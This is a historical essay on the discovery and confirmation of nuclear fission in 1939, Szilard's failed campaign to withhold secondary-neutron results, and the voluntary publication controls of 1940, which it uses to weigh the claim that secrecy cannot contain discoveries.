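# The confirmation of nuclear fission in early 1939 and the argument that secrecy cannot contain discoveries

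## How fission was discovered and confirmed, 1934 to February 1939

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into two large fragments, which releases energy. Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, published the first sound evidence of it on 6 January 1939, and by the end of that month physicists in Copenhagen, New York, Baltimore, Washington, Paris and Berkeley had confirmed it. People who doubt that secrecy can contain a discovery cite how quickly this confirmation came, and some of them expect the key ideas of artificial intelligence (AI) to spread just as fast. The British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow made the argument about secrecy as early as 1939. According to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), he saw no ethical problem in making an atomic bomb because he thought there was no secret, since every large laboratory on earth would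 get the same results.

### Nuclei, neutrons and isotopes

The nucleus of an atom consists of protons, which carry a positive charge, and neutrons, which carry none. The number of protons, called the atomic number, determines the chemical element. Barium has 56 protons and uranium has 92. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes. Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235. The number in an isotope's name is its total number of protons and neutrons.

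Many heavy nuclei are radioactive. Some emit an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons) and move back two places in the periodic table. In beta decay, a neutron turns into a proton and the nucleus emits an electron, moving forward one place. Each radioactive isotope has its own half-life, the time in which half of any sample decays, and experimenters in the 1930s used half-lives to tell unknown substances apart.

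James Chadwick identified the neutron at Cambridge in 1932. Because neutrons have no charge, nuclei do not repel them, so physicists immediately had a new way to reach the nucleus. A nucleus that splits releases a few neutrons, called secondary neutrons. If the neutrons from each fission cause, on average, at least one more fission, the result is a chain reaction, which both reactors and bombs depend on. In January 1939 nobody had shown that secondary neutrons existed.

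### Why good laboratories missed it

In the spring of 1934, Enrico Fermi and his group in Rome began firing neutrons at one element after another. They hoped that a uranium nucleus would absorb a neutron, undergo beta decay and become element 93, heavier than any element known. The uranium produced a mixture with at least five half-lives. Fermi (1934), in *Possible Production of Elements of Atomic Number Higher than 92*, described how they tried to identify the component with a 13-minute half-life by elimination. When they precipitated manganese dioxide out of the irradiated solution, the 13-minute activity came down with it, while uranium and its neighbours stayed in solution. In this way they excluded nearly every element from uranium down to lead, number 82, but they did not check lighter ones. They reasoned that the substance might be element 93.

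Fermi called any definite hypothesis premature, but almost everyone else accepted that the new elements existed. In December 1938 he received the Nobel Prize, partly for them.

Stopping at lead was less careless than it now looks. No one had ever seen a neutron knock anything bigger than an alpha particle out of a nucleus, and a good theory explained why. George Gamow had shown in 1928 that a charged piece leaving a nucleus has to get through a barrier of electrical repulsion, and that its chance of escaping falls exponentially as the charges of the two separating parts become more equal. According to *On the belated discovery of fission* (Pearson, 2015), this theory implied that uranium struck by a slow neutron would break into equal halves 10⁻⁴⁵³ times as often as it would emit an alpha particle. The calculation was sound for a piece tunnelling out of an otherwise passive nucleus, but in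 fission the whole nucleus changes shape.

The chemistry was also misleading. Fermi's group expected element 93 to behave like rhenium, and they found something that did. It was probably technetium, element 43, a fission product that nobody had yet discovered. Emilio Segrè, who was in the group and later co-discovered technetium, recounted their mistake in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (1989) and called the whole history a comedy of errors.

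The German chemist Ida Noddack, a co-discoverer of rhenium, did make the right suggestion in 1934. She objected that Fermi should have compared his substance with all the known elements, and wrote that heavy nuclei bombarded with neutrons might conceivably "break into several large fragments", in the English version given by the Nuclear Museum in the United States. Segrè says that the physicists in Rome, Berlin and Paris all knew her article. None of them acted on it, and she did no experiment herself. According to Pearson, Segrè suggested in 1967 that one possible reason was that colleagues suspected Noddack and her husband of making premature claims, because the couple had earlier mistakenly announced the discovery of element 43.

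Meanwhile, several groups produced fission without recognizing it. In Rome, Fermi's group put irradiated uranium in front of a detector to look for new alpha particles, and covered it with thin aluminium foil to block the ordinary ones. The foil also stopped the fission fragments. Physicists in Zurich ran a similar experiment, and Segrè had heard that they saw the fragments' huge pulses but blamed the detector. Strassmann thought he had found barium in irradiated uranium in 1936, but Lise Meitner, who led the physics side of the Berlin work, told him in effect to leave such matters to physicists and throw the result away. In Paris, Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavel Savić found a substance with a half-life of 3.5 hours, and by July 1938 they had established that it behaved in nearly every respect like lanthanum, element 57. It was lanthanum, but they could not believe that uranium had turned into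 an element 35 places away, and a slight separation from lanthanum in their final test, perhaps due to contamination with yttrium, seemed to justify their doubt.

Philip Abelson, a student at Berkeley, made a few runs on uranium as early as 1936 at Segrè's urging, using the laboratory's cyclotron as a strong neutron source. By January 1939 he was working hard on the supposed new elements. His teacher Luis Alvarez later said, in a recording on the American Institute of Physics (AIP) website, that Abelson would have discovered fission within another few weeks, "guaranteed".

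These near misses count both for and against the argument that secrecy cannot contain discoveries. So many groups had parts of the answer that silence in Berlin probably would not have delayed the discovery for long. Abelson is the best example, though Alvarez was speaking in hindsight about his own student. But from May 1934 to December 1938, several of the best laboratories in the world had the evidence and failed to recognize fission, even though no secrecy hindered them.

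### Barium, and an explanation

By 1938 Hahn, Strassmann and Meitner had spent years on the uranium puzzle. Meitner, an Austrian of Jewish descent, lost the protection of her citizenship when Germany annexed Austria. She fled in July and ended up in Stockholm. Hahn and Strassmann continued the work without her and wrote to her often.

That autumn they were studying three radioactive products, with half-lives of about 14 minutes, 86 minutes and 250 to 300 hours, which they took to be isotopes of radium, element 88. Radium is chemically very similar to barium, so chemists collect a few atoms of radium by adding ordinary barium as a carrier and precipitating the two together. They then separate the two by repeatedly crystallising the mixture, which concentrates the radium in some portions and depletes it in others. This separation failed with the new substances, whose radioactivity stayed evenly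 spread through the barium.

To check their method, they crystallised the longest-lived substance together with a genuine isotope of radium. Only the genuine radium became concentrated. Hahn and Strassmann (1939), in *Concerning the Existence of Alkaline Earth Metals Resulting from Neutron Irradiation*, concluded that as chemists they had to call the substance barium. They added that, as "nuclear chemists" working close to physics, they could not yet take so drastic a step, and that a series of coincidences might have deceived them. They noticed that the mass numbers of barium and technetium, 138 and 101, add up to 239, which is uranium-238 plus a neutron. But the charges did not fit, since 56 and 43 make 99 and uranium has only 92.

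Hahn had written to Meitner about the barium on the night of 19 December, before he told his colleagues in Berlin. The journal received the paper on the 22nd. Meitner spent Christmas in Kungälv, a small town near Gothenburg, with her nephew Otto Frisch, a physicist at Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. They discussed the result on a walk in the snow and worked out the physics on scraps of paper.

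Meitner and Frisch treated the nucleus as a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds a drop together, but the protons in a nucleus repel one another, and the more protons there are, the more they weaken the tension. In *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, Meitner and Frisch (1939) estimated that the tension would vanish at an atomic number of about 100. Uranium, at 92, is therefore only just stable. If it captures a neutron, the added energy makes the drop wobble, and it may stretch, narrow in the middle and divide. If one part is barium, with atomic number 56, the other must be krypton, with 36, because the two numbers have to add up to 92.

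They could also say how much energy this would release, and could do so in two ways. The two newly formed fragments are both positively charged and almost touching, so they fly apart. Their energy of repulsion is the product of the charges divided by the distance between their centres, times a constant. In the units of nuclear physics (millions of electronvolts, MeV, and femtometres, fm, each a millionth of a billionth of a metre) the constant is 1.44:

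56 × 36 × 1.44 ÷ 14.5 ≈ 200 MeV

Meitner and Frisch's published paper gives only the result. The calculation here follows a modern annotator of the paper, and 14.5 fm is roughly the distance implied by the nuclear radii accepted at the time. Modern radii are smaller and give about 248 MeV, so the estimate of 200 MeV was a little lucky.

The other way to estimate the energy was from the mass lost. Nuclei in the middle of the periodic table hold their particles more tightly than uranium does, so when uranium splits into two of them, about a fifth of a proton's mass disappears. By Einstein's relation between mass and energy, a proton's mass is equivalent to 938 MeV, so a fifth of it is equivalent to about 190 MeV. The two estimates agreed, and the barium no longer conflicted with physics. Ordinary radioactive decay releases several MeV, and the most energetic chemical reactions release a few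 electronvolts, tens of millions of times less than fission.

Frisch put the idea to Bohr in Copenhagen on 3 January. The conversation took five minutes because Bohr agreed at once. He was surprised only that he had not thought of it himself. Frisch soon named the process "fission", the word an American biologist, William Arnold, gave him when he asked what the division of a cell is called.

### From Copenhagen to Berkeley

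Stuewer (1985), in *Bringing the news of fission to America*, reconstructed what happened next largely from the participants' letters. Before Bohr left for a semester at Princeton on 7 January, he promised Frisch that he would say nothing in America until he heard that the paper by Frisch and Meitner was in press, because he wanted them to get the credit. On the nine-day crossing he worked through the theory with his collaborator Léon Rosenfeld, but he forgot to mention the promise. They docked in New York on the afternoon of 16 January, and Rosenfeld took the train to Princeton with the physicist John Wheeler, who was running the physics journal club that evening. When Wheeler asked whether he had anything to report, Rosenfeld told the club everything.

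Barschall, who was in the audience, says in *Reminiscences of the Early Days of Fission* (1987) that this was the first news of fission to reach physicists in the United States. The table uses Stuewer's dates, except that the Paris entry comes from AIP's *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942* and the Berlin date from Pearson.

| Date, 1939 | Place | Event | How the news had reached them |
|---|---|---|---|
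| 6 January | Berlin | Hahn and Strassmann's paper appears | Their own work |
| 13 January | Copenhagen | Frisch detects the fragments | His own work with Meitner |
| 16 January | Princeton | Rosenfeld tells the journal club | From Bohr, on board ship |
| 25 January | Columbia University, New York | Anderson, Dunning and colleagues detect the fragments | From visitors to Princeton, then from Bohr in person |
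| 26 January | Washington | Bohr and Fermi announce fission at a conference on low temperatures | – |
| 28 January, morning | Johns Hopkins University, Baltimore | Fowler and Dodson detect the fragments | Probably from colleagues at the conference |
| 28 January | Carnegie Institution, Washington | Roberts, Meyer and Hafstad detect the fragments, and show them to Bohr and Fermi that night | At the conference |
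| Late January | Paris | Frédéric Joliot detects the fragments | He was not at the conference |
| 31 January | Berkeley | Alvarez and Green detect the fragments | From a newspaper, then a telegram |

Columbia had its result the night before Bohr spoke in public. Isidor Rabi had brought the news back from Princeton, and Fermi, who had just emigrated and joined the Columbia faculty, had heard it from Willis Lamb, another visitor to Princeton. On the 25th Bohr stopped at Columbia to look for Fermi on his way to Washington, found a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, and told him instead. Fermi and Anderson planned a test that day. Fermi then had to leave for the conference, and Anderson did the experiment with John Dunning and others.

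People who were there remembered some of this differently, and where their memories conflict with the letters, the letters are better evidence. Wheeler recalled that Bohr kept silent until the second day of the conference, when someone handed him the issue with Hahn and Strassmann's paper. But Bohr had already mentioned seeing the paper at Princeton in a postscript to his letter of 20 January. Some popular accounts say Berkeley confirmed fission before the conference closed on the 28th, but Alvarez got the details by telegram on the morning of the 31st and saw the pulses that afternoon. Badash and colleagues write that Bohr learned of Frisch's experiment by telegram, but Bohr wrote in his letter of 3 February that he first learned of it after the conference, from a passing remark in a letter from his son.

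Frisch mailed his results to the journal *Nature* in the early hours of 17 January but did not write to Bohr until the 22nd, and the letter did not arrive until 2 February. He later explained that he had thought the experiment was only extra evidence for a discovery already made. So when the Columbia group did the same experiment on 25 January, they did not know that Frisch had done it on the 13th.

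The paper by Meitner and Frisch appeared on 11 February and Frisch's own on 18 February, after every laboratory in the table had finished its work. On 10 February Hahn and Strassmann, no longer in doubt, published what they headed the "final proof" of barium, in *Proof of the Formation of Active Isotopes of Barium from Uranium*. By then Bohr had argued, in a letter to the *Physical Review* dated 7 February, that the rare isotope uranium-235 accounts for most of the fission that slow neutrons cause. He was right, and separating that isotope later became a large part of the difficulty of making a bomb.

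### Why the test took an evening

A laboratory needed little equipment for Frisch's experiment. *Physical Evidence for the Division of Heavy Nuclei under Neutron Bombardment* (Frisch, 1939) describes a small gas-filled chamber lined with uranium, with a neutron source beside it. A charged particle crossing the gas knocks electrons off the atoms, leaving pairs of ions, and an amplifier turns these into an electrical pulse. More ion pairs produce a bigger pulse.

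Uranium constantly emits alpha particles, but each carries only 4 to 5 MeV. The largest pulses Frisch saw came from particles that had lost at least 70 MeV inside the chamber, about fifteen times as much, and had made at least 2 million ion pairs. He set his counter to ignore anything below 500,000 ion pairs, or about 17 MeV, which is more than any single alpha particle from uranium can supply. He then counted about 15 pulses a minute. When he removed either the neutrons or the uranium, he counted none in several hours of check runs. Small pulses could still have piled up by chance and passed for large ones, so he varied the strength of the neutron source. The count rose in proportion to it, whereas chance pile-ups would have risen faster.

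Chambers, amplifiers and neutron sources were ordinary equipment in nuclear physics by then. Anderson had already built an ionisation chamber. Dunning fetched an old neutron source from the thirteenth floor and saw about one huge pulse a minute. He suspected a loose contact, tried a different source and saw about seven a minute before they stopped at 11 p.m. The Carnegie group took two days only because their accelerator's vacuum system leaked. Pearson points out that the experiment would have been no harder in 1935, and that only a sheet of foil had kept the Rome group from doing it. Physicists had no reason to look for large pulses until Hahn and Strassmann found barium and the idea of fission explained it.

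Not everyone joined in, however. Robert Oppenheimer, who taught at both Berkeley and the California Institute of Technology, told his Caltech colleagues the news, but none of them pursued it because they were busy with light elements. Badash and colleagues conclude that to pursue fission, a laboratory needed an active group, suitable apparatus and research already close to the subject. Those conditions describe a much narrower set than Snow's "every large laboratory".

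### Confirmation and rediscovery

Hardly anyone in these weeks tried to keep fission secret for security reasons. Hahn and Strassmann sent their result to a journal within days of getting it. Bohr kept quiet about the explanation of that result to protect credit for it, but the result itself was already in print, and the man who revealed the explanation did not know Bohr was keeping it quiet. But Edward Teller, one of the organisers of the Washington conference, remembered a neighbour whispering that perhaps they should not discuss fission, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Niels Bohr Announces the Discovery of Fission*. And on 27 January Dunning wrote in his notebook that the Columbia group had agreed to keep its work "rigorously quiet" because of the possible international consequences of releasing atomic energy. By then Bohr and Fermi had told a roomful of physicists about fission, and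 on 28 January it was on the front page of a Washington newspaper.

The speed of the work in January 1939 therefore shows how quickly physicists could confirm a result that had already been announced. Independent rediscovery, which means reaching a result without having been told it, can take much longer. The Columbia group thought of Frisch's test on their own, but only after hearing that uranium splits. We cannot tell from the dates in the table how soon they would have discovered this themselves if Hahn and Strassmann had kept their barium finding secret.

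## Szilard's failed attempt to stop publication, February to April 1939

Leo Szilard had worried about nuclear secrecy for more than five years before anyone discovered fission. He was a Hungarian physicist who left Berlin in 1933, soon after Hitler came to power, and settled in London. That September, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed talk of using atomic energy as "moonshine". According to Badash and colleagues, the remark bothered Szilard, and on a walk through London he saw how Rutherford might be wrong. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, it could sustain a chain reaction.

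Szilard applied for a patent on the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. Historians disagree about what he wanted from the patent. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), treats it as the only way a scientist could then control how his work was used. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), the historian Wellerstein told Grace, who studied Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that Szilard was trying to interest the British military. MIRI's summary of Grace's study, *New report* (2015), leaves his intention open and concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

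The patent also lacked an essential part, since Szilard knew of no nuclear process that would do what he described. He tried candidates such as beryllium and indium, then gave up. According to the notes to his draft memoir, *America 1938 through November 1940*, he wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 asking it to withdraw the patent. Hahn and Strassmann's paper reached its journal the next day. On 26 January he cancelled the request by telegram.

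In 1935 he had also written to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, proposing that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share results in the "dangerous zone" only with one another. Weart reports that the leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted patents for the money, and scientific secrecy was alien to them. Szilard had warned Lindemann that many people would think it premature to act "until it will be too late to take any action".

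### The number worth hiding

By the end of January 1939 fission itself was public, but nobody had yet detected the secondary neutrons, let alone counted them. Call their average number per fission ν, and the share of them that cause another fission p. The rest are lost: some escape through the surface, impurities absorb some, and uranium itself absorbs others without splitting. Each fission then causes, on average, k further fissions, where

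k = ν × p

The reaction sustains itself only if k is at least 1, so p must be at least 1/ν. The table gives the two estimates of ν physicists made that spring and the true value. The last column shows what becomes of 1,000 initial fissions after ten rounds if p is 40 per cent.

| Source of the figure | Neutrons per fission (ν) | Share that must cause another fission (1/ν) | k if the share is 40% | Fissions in the tenth round, from 1,000 |
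|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia estimate | about 2 | 50% | 0.8 | about 107 |
| True value | about 2.5 | 40% | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| Paris estimate | about 3.5 | 29% | 1.4 | about 28,900 |

With the same uranium in the same arrangement, the reaction dies out if the Columbia figure is right and grows nearly thirtyfold if the Paris figure is right. A physicist would therefore think a chain reaction barely possible if he believed the Columbia figure, but likely if he believed the Paris one.

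Once fission was known, many people thought of looking for these neutrons. Dunning, at Columbia, wrote in his notebook on 26 January that they were "highly important", because they could make the reaction perpetuate itself. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) writes that Fermi, Joliot and Oppenheimer independently saw that fission might allow a chain reaction, all within about a week. He counts only two people who had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in the six years before fission was discovered, Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau.

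Neutrons from fission were harder to detect than the fragments because they have no charge and so make no direct pulse in an ionisation chamber. An experimenter also has to distinguish a few new neutrons from the many he is firing at the uranium. Szilard decided to cause fission with slow neutrons and look for fast ones, which could only have come from the splitting nuclei. He had no job, and he borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend, rented a gram of radium, and had a block of beryllium sent from England. Gamma rays from the radium knock slow neutrons out of the beryllium. On 3 March, at Columbia, where Szilard was a guest, he and Walter Zinn put uranium next to this source and detected the fast neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi's group was running a different experiment, which at first worked poorly because its source gave off fast neutrons. The group borrowed Szilard's source and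 found the neutrons from fission too.

### "Nuts!"

Szilard began his campaign for secrecy before he had any results to withhold. He heard about fission in January from his friend Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian physicist at Princeton, and wanted to reach Fermi and Joliot at once because they were the most likely to think of secondary neutrons. But by his own account, he went out in the rain without overshoes, caught a cold and spent a week or more in bed. By the time he recovered, Fermi had discussed the idea at the Washington conference.

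Szilard asked Rabi to tell Fermi that the possibility of a chain reaction should be kept secret. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, he said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". Szilard thought afterwards that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the danger, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) quotes his later remark that they rarely disagreed about science but always about "principles of action in the face of the approaching war".

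On 2 February Szilard sent Joliot a tentative letter, the first in an exchange of letters and cables that survives in Szilard's papers. He said he was writing only to explain a cable that he might have to send in some weeks. If fission released more than one neutron, he warned, a chain reaction might lead to bombs that would be extremely dangerous, particularly "in the hands of certain governments". Some physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publication but had decided nothing, and he would cable if they did.

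Joliot did not reply. Two days later Fermi wrote to ask him to help another refugee, and mentioned that he was working on fission and supposed every nuclear laboratory was. According to Weart, Fermi did not mention secrecy. The French had a private letter from Szilard about a plan that might come to nothing, and a letter from a Nobel laureate who sounded like a competitor. Weeks passed without a cable. Lew Kowarski, who worked with Joliot and Hans von Halban on the French experiment, recalled that they assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, so they published.

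### From the first French note to the telegram

On 16 March, the day after German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, the Columbia physicists sent two papers on secondary neutrons to the *Physical Review*. That weekend Szilard, Fermi and Teller met in Washington to decide whether the journal should print them. Fermi wanted to publish, but after a long argument with Szilard and Teller, who were against it, he said that this was a democracy and he would go along with the majority. The journal agreed to hold the papers.

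Then they learned that *Nature* had published a note by Halban, Joliot and Kowarski reporting that fission releases neutrons. Weart dates the note to 16 March and Ord to 18 March. The 18th is almost certainly right, because it was a Saturday, the day on which the journal's other issues that spring were dated, and a press release summarising the note was dated 16 March.

Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the French had not yet published the number of neutrons per fission, and that if the Americans kept withholding their results, Joliot would have to do the same, since they could read his work without sharing their own. Fermi was unconvinced, but he agreed to leave the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, who was slow to decide.

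While Pegram deliberated, Szilard and his friends worked out a proper scheme. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee physicist who knew Halban well, sent Halban a long telegram that he and Szilard had drafted. Authors would still send papers to journals, and the date of receipt would prove who had been first, but the journals would not print the papers until it was certain that they could do no harm. In the meantime, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. The scheme added one improvement to Szilard's 1935 plan by letting physicists keep quiet without losing credit for their discoveries.

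Support came quickly. Weisskopf cabled Patrick Blackett in Manchester, and Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac in Cambridge. Blackett and John Cockcroft, another leading British physicist, promised their support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. In the United States, the Carnegie group in Washington agreed to withhold further papers, and the organisers recruited Maurice Goldhaber at the University of Illinois and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*. Tate saw nearly every important physics paper in the country and could put newcomers in touch with the organisers.

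Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion and thought military experts would find out anything important anyway. He still agreed to take part and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to check with him before publishing, though he apparently did not mail it immediately.

### Why the French refused

The French cabled back on about 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. They had received Szilard's letter but not the promised cable. They had also just learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press on 24 February about neutrons that Richard Roberts had found at the Carnegie Institution. Szilard replied that these neutrons were harmless and that Roberts's group had joined the agreement, and he asked whether the French would delay their papers too. By 7 April Joliot had replied, "my opinion is to publish now".

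The objection about Roberts rested on a confusion. His group had detected delayed neutrons, which the radioactive fragments give off in the seconds after fission and which are far too few to sustain a chain reaction. The February release avoided this confusion, but a second one, on 16 March, described the French discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie result. Weart thinks the French had very likely seen the second release, which would have led them to believe that the secret was out and that they had lost the credit for it. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945, also blames a publication, a letter that reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the effort to withhold results.

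The French team later recalled other reasons, which Weart collected. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. He and his colleagues also feared that somebody else would publish first, and they needed to be first to raise money for the nuclear power industry they hoped to start. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact when, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind it. They also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. They did not expect a bomb for many years, if ever, because they pictured one as tons of natural uranium. They were right that such a device would not work, and nobody had yet seriously considered separating enough uranium-235.

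Joliot gave fewer reasons in his own letter to Szilard of 19 April. He wrote that other people were working on the problem and that scientific journals and newspapers had already explained what it meant for energy. He said these were his only reasons. He accepted an agreement in principle, provided that it covered every laboratory able to work on the question. He would be unlikely to mention funding or priority in a polite letter to a rival, so the later recollections may well be true. But the letter is better evidence of what he was prepared to defend at the time, and it contains no objection to secrecy as such.

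Historians explain the failure differently. Richard Rhodes, whose history of the bomb is one of Ord's main sources, treats openness as central. Scientists published all their results so that others could correct their errors. Bohr had spent decades building physics into an international community, and he saw secrecy as a threat to the way science worked. Weart records the same convictions but gives more weight to accidents of timing, and concludes that the scheme came "within an inch of success".

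The physicists' actions support Weart here. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality but agreed to be outvoted. Bohr objected, then drafted his letter to Copenhagen. Joliot would have joined a pact if it had been complete. All three sincerely believed in open publication, but none treated it as a reason to refuse regardless of what the others did. Weart suggests that the French might have found the plan more believable if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

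Pegram decided soon afterwards that Columbia should publish. He did not know how many people Szilard had recruited. Pegram later told Szilard that a misunderstanding had also played a part. Rabi had visited Illinois, found that Goldhaber knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that they had leaked. In fact, Szilard had told Goldhaber himself, and Goldhaber had promised to keep quiet. The *Physical Review* published the papers in its 15 April issue.

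### What the second French paper set off

On 7 April the French sent their estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission to *Nature*, which published it on 22 April. Their figure of about 3.5 was one too high and made a chain reaction look considerably easier than it was.

German physicists reacted within days. At Göttingen, Wilhelm Hanle gave a talk on a "uranium burner", and his superior, Georg Joos, wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education. The ministry called a conference for 29 April, which decided to secure all the uranium in Germany. Separately, the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office on 24 April about a possible explosive. That summer the army set up an office for nuclear research. According to Badash and colleagues, no other great power had a military office working only on uses of fission when war broke out in September.

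In Britain the paper alarmed George Thomson of Imperial College, London, and by 26 April a minister was asking the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain as much Belgian uranium as they could. Evidence of a similar reaction in the Soviet Union is weaker. Weart says only that news of the French work may have prompted Igor Kurchatov and others to write to the Academy of Sciences about uranium.

MIRI's summary states that Joliot's publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes, which is too strong for Britain, at least. The government's chief scientific adviser, Henry Tizard, did not believe in the bomb, and the British work nearly lapsed after war broke out. It recovered in the spring of 1940, when Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough. But the dates leave little doubt that the French number made officials in both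 countries act when they did. The Columbia papers, which gave a less encouraging figure, had come out a week earlier in the United States, but they may not have reached Europe by then, since Bohr's Atlantic crossing had taken nine days.

### Hopeless, or badly organised?

C. P. Snow argued in a September 1939 editorial that secrecy was hopeless and predicted that the other big laboratories would catch up within a year. The *Manawatu Times*, a New Zealand newspaper, reprinted the editorial after Hiroshima in *Atomic Possibilities Were Not So Very Secret* (1945). The spring's events seem to support Snow's view. Groups in New York and Paris found the secondary neutrons within weeks of each other, and neither had learned the result from the other. Badash and colleagues likewise write that there was "no chance" of suppressing such information in January, when Dunning's group agreed to keep quiet.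 Ord says much the same, but about the period after April, once the two French papers were in print.

Weart answers that very few people were doing the experiment. It took ingenuity, a strong source and an interest in chain reactions, and he finds only two groups at work on it, although each imagined competitors everywhere. His count may be slightly low, since Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote in early February that Alvarez was also looking for neutrons from fission. Still, a pact could have covered New York, Paris and Berkeley. The fact that two friendly laboratories made the same discovery shows that it was within reach of good physicists, but not that a German laboratory was about to make it.

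It probably would have done so before long. Germany had capable nuclear physicists, who saw the importance of the French figure immediately, and the Columbia experiment had taken one afternoon once the radium and beryllium were in place. Part of the secret was also already out. After 18 March, a pact could have hidden how many neutrons fission released, but not that it released any. Weart's "inch" fairly describes how close Szilard came to an agreement, but the agreement might have caused a delay of only months. Even Snow allowed for such a delay, since he wanted America to have a six-month start.

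Szilard did not conclude that secrecy was impossible. On 5 July he wrote to Joliot that he regretted the failure, but as far as he could see, the really dangerous questions had not yet come up. If they did, he wrote, physicists might still hold back certain papers and set up "a sort of second line of defense".

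## What secrecy achieved after 1940

Szilard got his second line of defence within a year. By the summer of 1940, American physicists were voluntarily withholding their fission results from publication.

*The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) reports that the German government stopped open publication in the autumn of 1939. French and British scientists also stopped publishing after war broke out, but Americans continued. Szilard appealed to Lyman Briggs, who chaired the US government's small uranium committee, and even suggested paying young physicists to hold back papers, since they still had reputations to build. The committee did nothing. When it met on 27 April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the physicists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary on themselves.

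Szilard had first withheld his own work. In February he finished a long set of calculations showing that a nuclear reactor, which sustains a controlled chain reaction, would probably work. He sent them to the *Physical Review* and asked the journal not to print them until further notice. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson to hold back a doctoral thesis already in proof.

The next result was harder to keep secret. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. Graphite, a form of carbon, was the convenient choice, provided that it absorbed very few neutrons. That spring Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's absorption and found it very small. Szilard recalled that when he suggested keeping the figure secret, Fermi "really lost his temper". But Fermi did keep it secret after Pegram, who had decided in favour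 of publishing a year earlier, asked him to.

In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper he had written for the *Physical Review*. Turner argued that uranium-238, the common isotope, would absorb neutrons in a reactor and eventually turn into a new element, number 94, that would itself undergo fission. The element was later named plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from uranium, which is far easier than separating two isotopes of uranium. Turner thought his idea too speculative to do any harm. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which wrongly suggested that an official scheme was under way, and Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

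Then, on 15 June, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. They had made element 93, neptunium, which Fermi's group mistakenly thought it had found in 1934. Neptunium decays into plutonium, so the letter described the first step of Turner's route. Weart says the two men had not connected their work with the fission problem. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

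The protest helped a plan that Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already put forward. Breit had proposed to his division of the National Research Council that a committee control publication. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940, Weart to about the beginning of June. Breit became chairman of the subcommittee on uranium and, on his own initiative, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee passed the papers round by mail, released the harmless ones and showed the rest only to a limited number of researchers. Within a few weeks it controlled everything American journals printed on fission.

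The war had changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". German troops were then pursuing what remained of the French army. The war had also removed the competition that had wrecked Szilard's pact. Halban and Kowarski fled to England, and with European laboratories no longer publishing, an American who withheld results was much less likely to lose the credit to a foreign rival.

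Breit also protected American scientists' priority, since he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Szilard's 1939 scheme had included a similar protection, but it required laboratories in four countries to trust one another, while Breit needed only the cooperation of American journal editors. The arrangement worked for Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley, which identified plutonium and submitted its results in January 1941. Bernstein points out in *Secrets* that the *Physical Review* printed them in 1946 with a note that the authors had voluntarily withheld them.

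### Who else reached the withheld results

The table compares three withheld American results with what physicists elsewhere knew. Its dates come mainly from Weart and Ord.

| Withheld result | Germany | Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reactor can probably run on natural uranium (Szilard, February 1940) | Heisenberg, December 1939 | Halban and Kowarski brought their work from Paris in 1940 | Thought it impossible in 1940; corrected by espionage in 1943 |
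| Carbon absorbs very few neutrons (Anderson and Fermi, spring 1940) | Measured too high a value, January 1941 | Measured too high a value; the Americans corrected it | Found graphite suitable, and published this in 1940 |
| A reactor would make plutonium, which is fissionable (Turner, May 1940) | July 1940 | Early 1941 | Learned it through espionage, 1943 |

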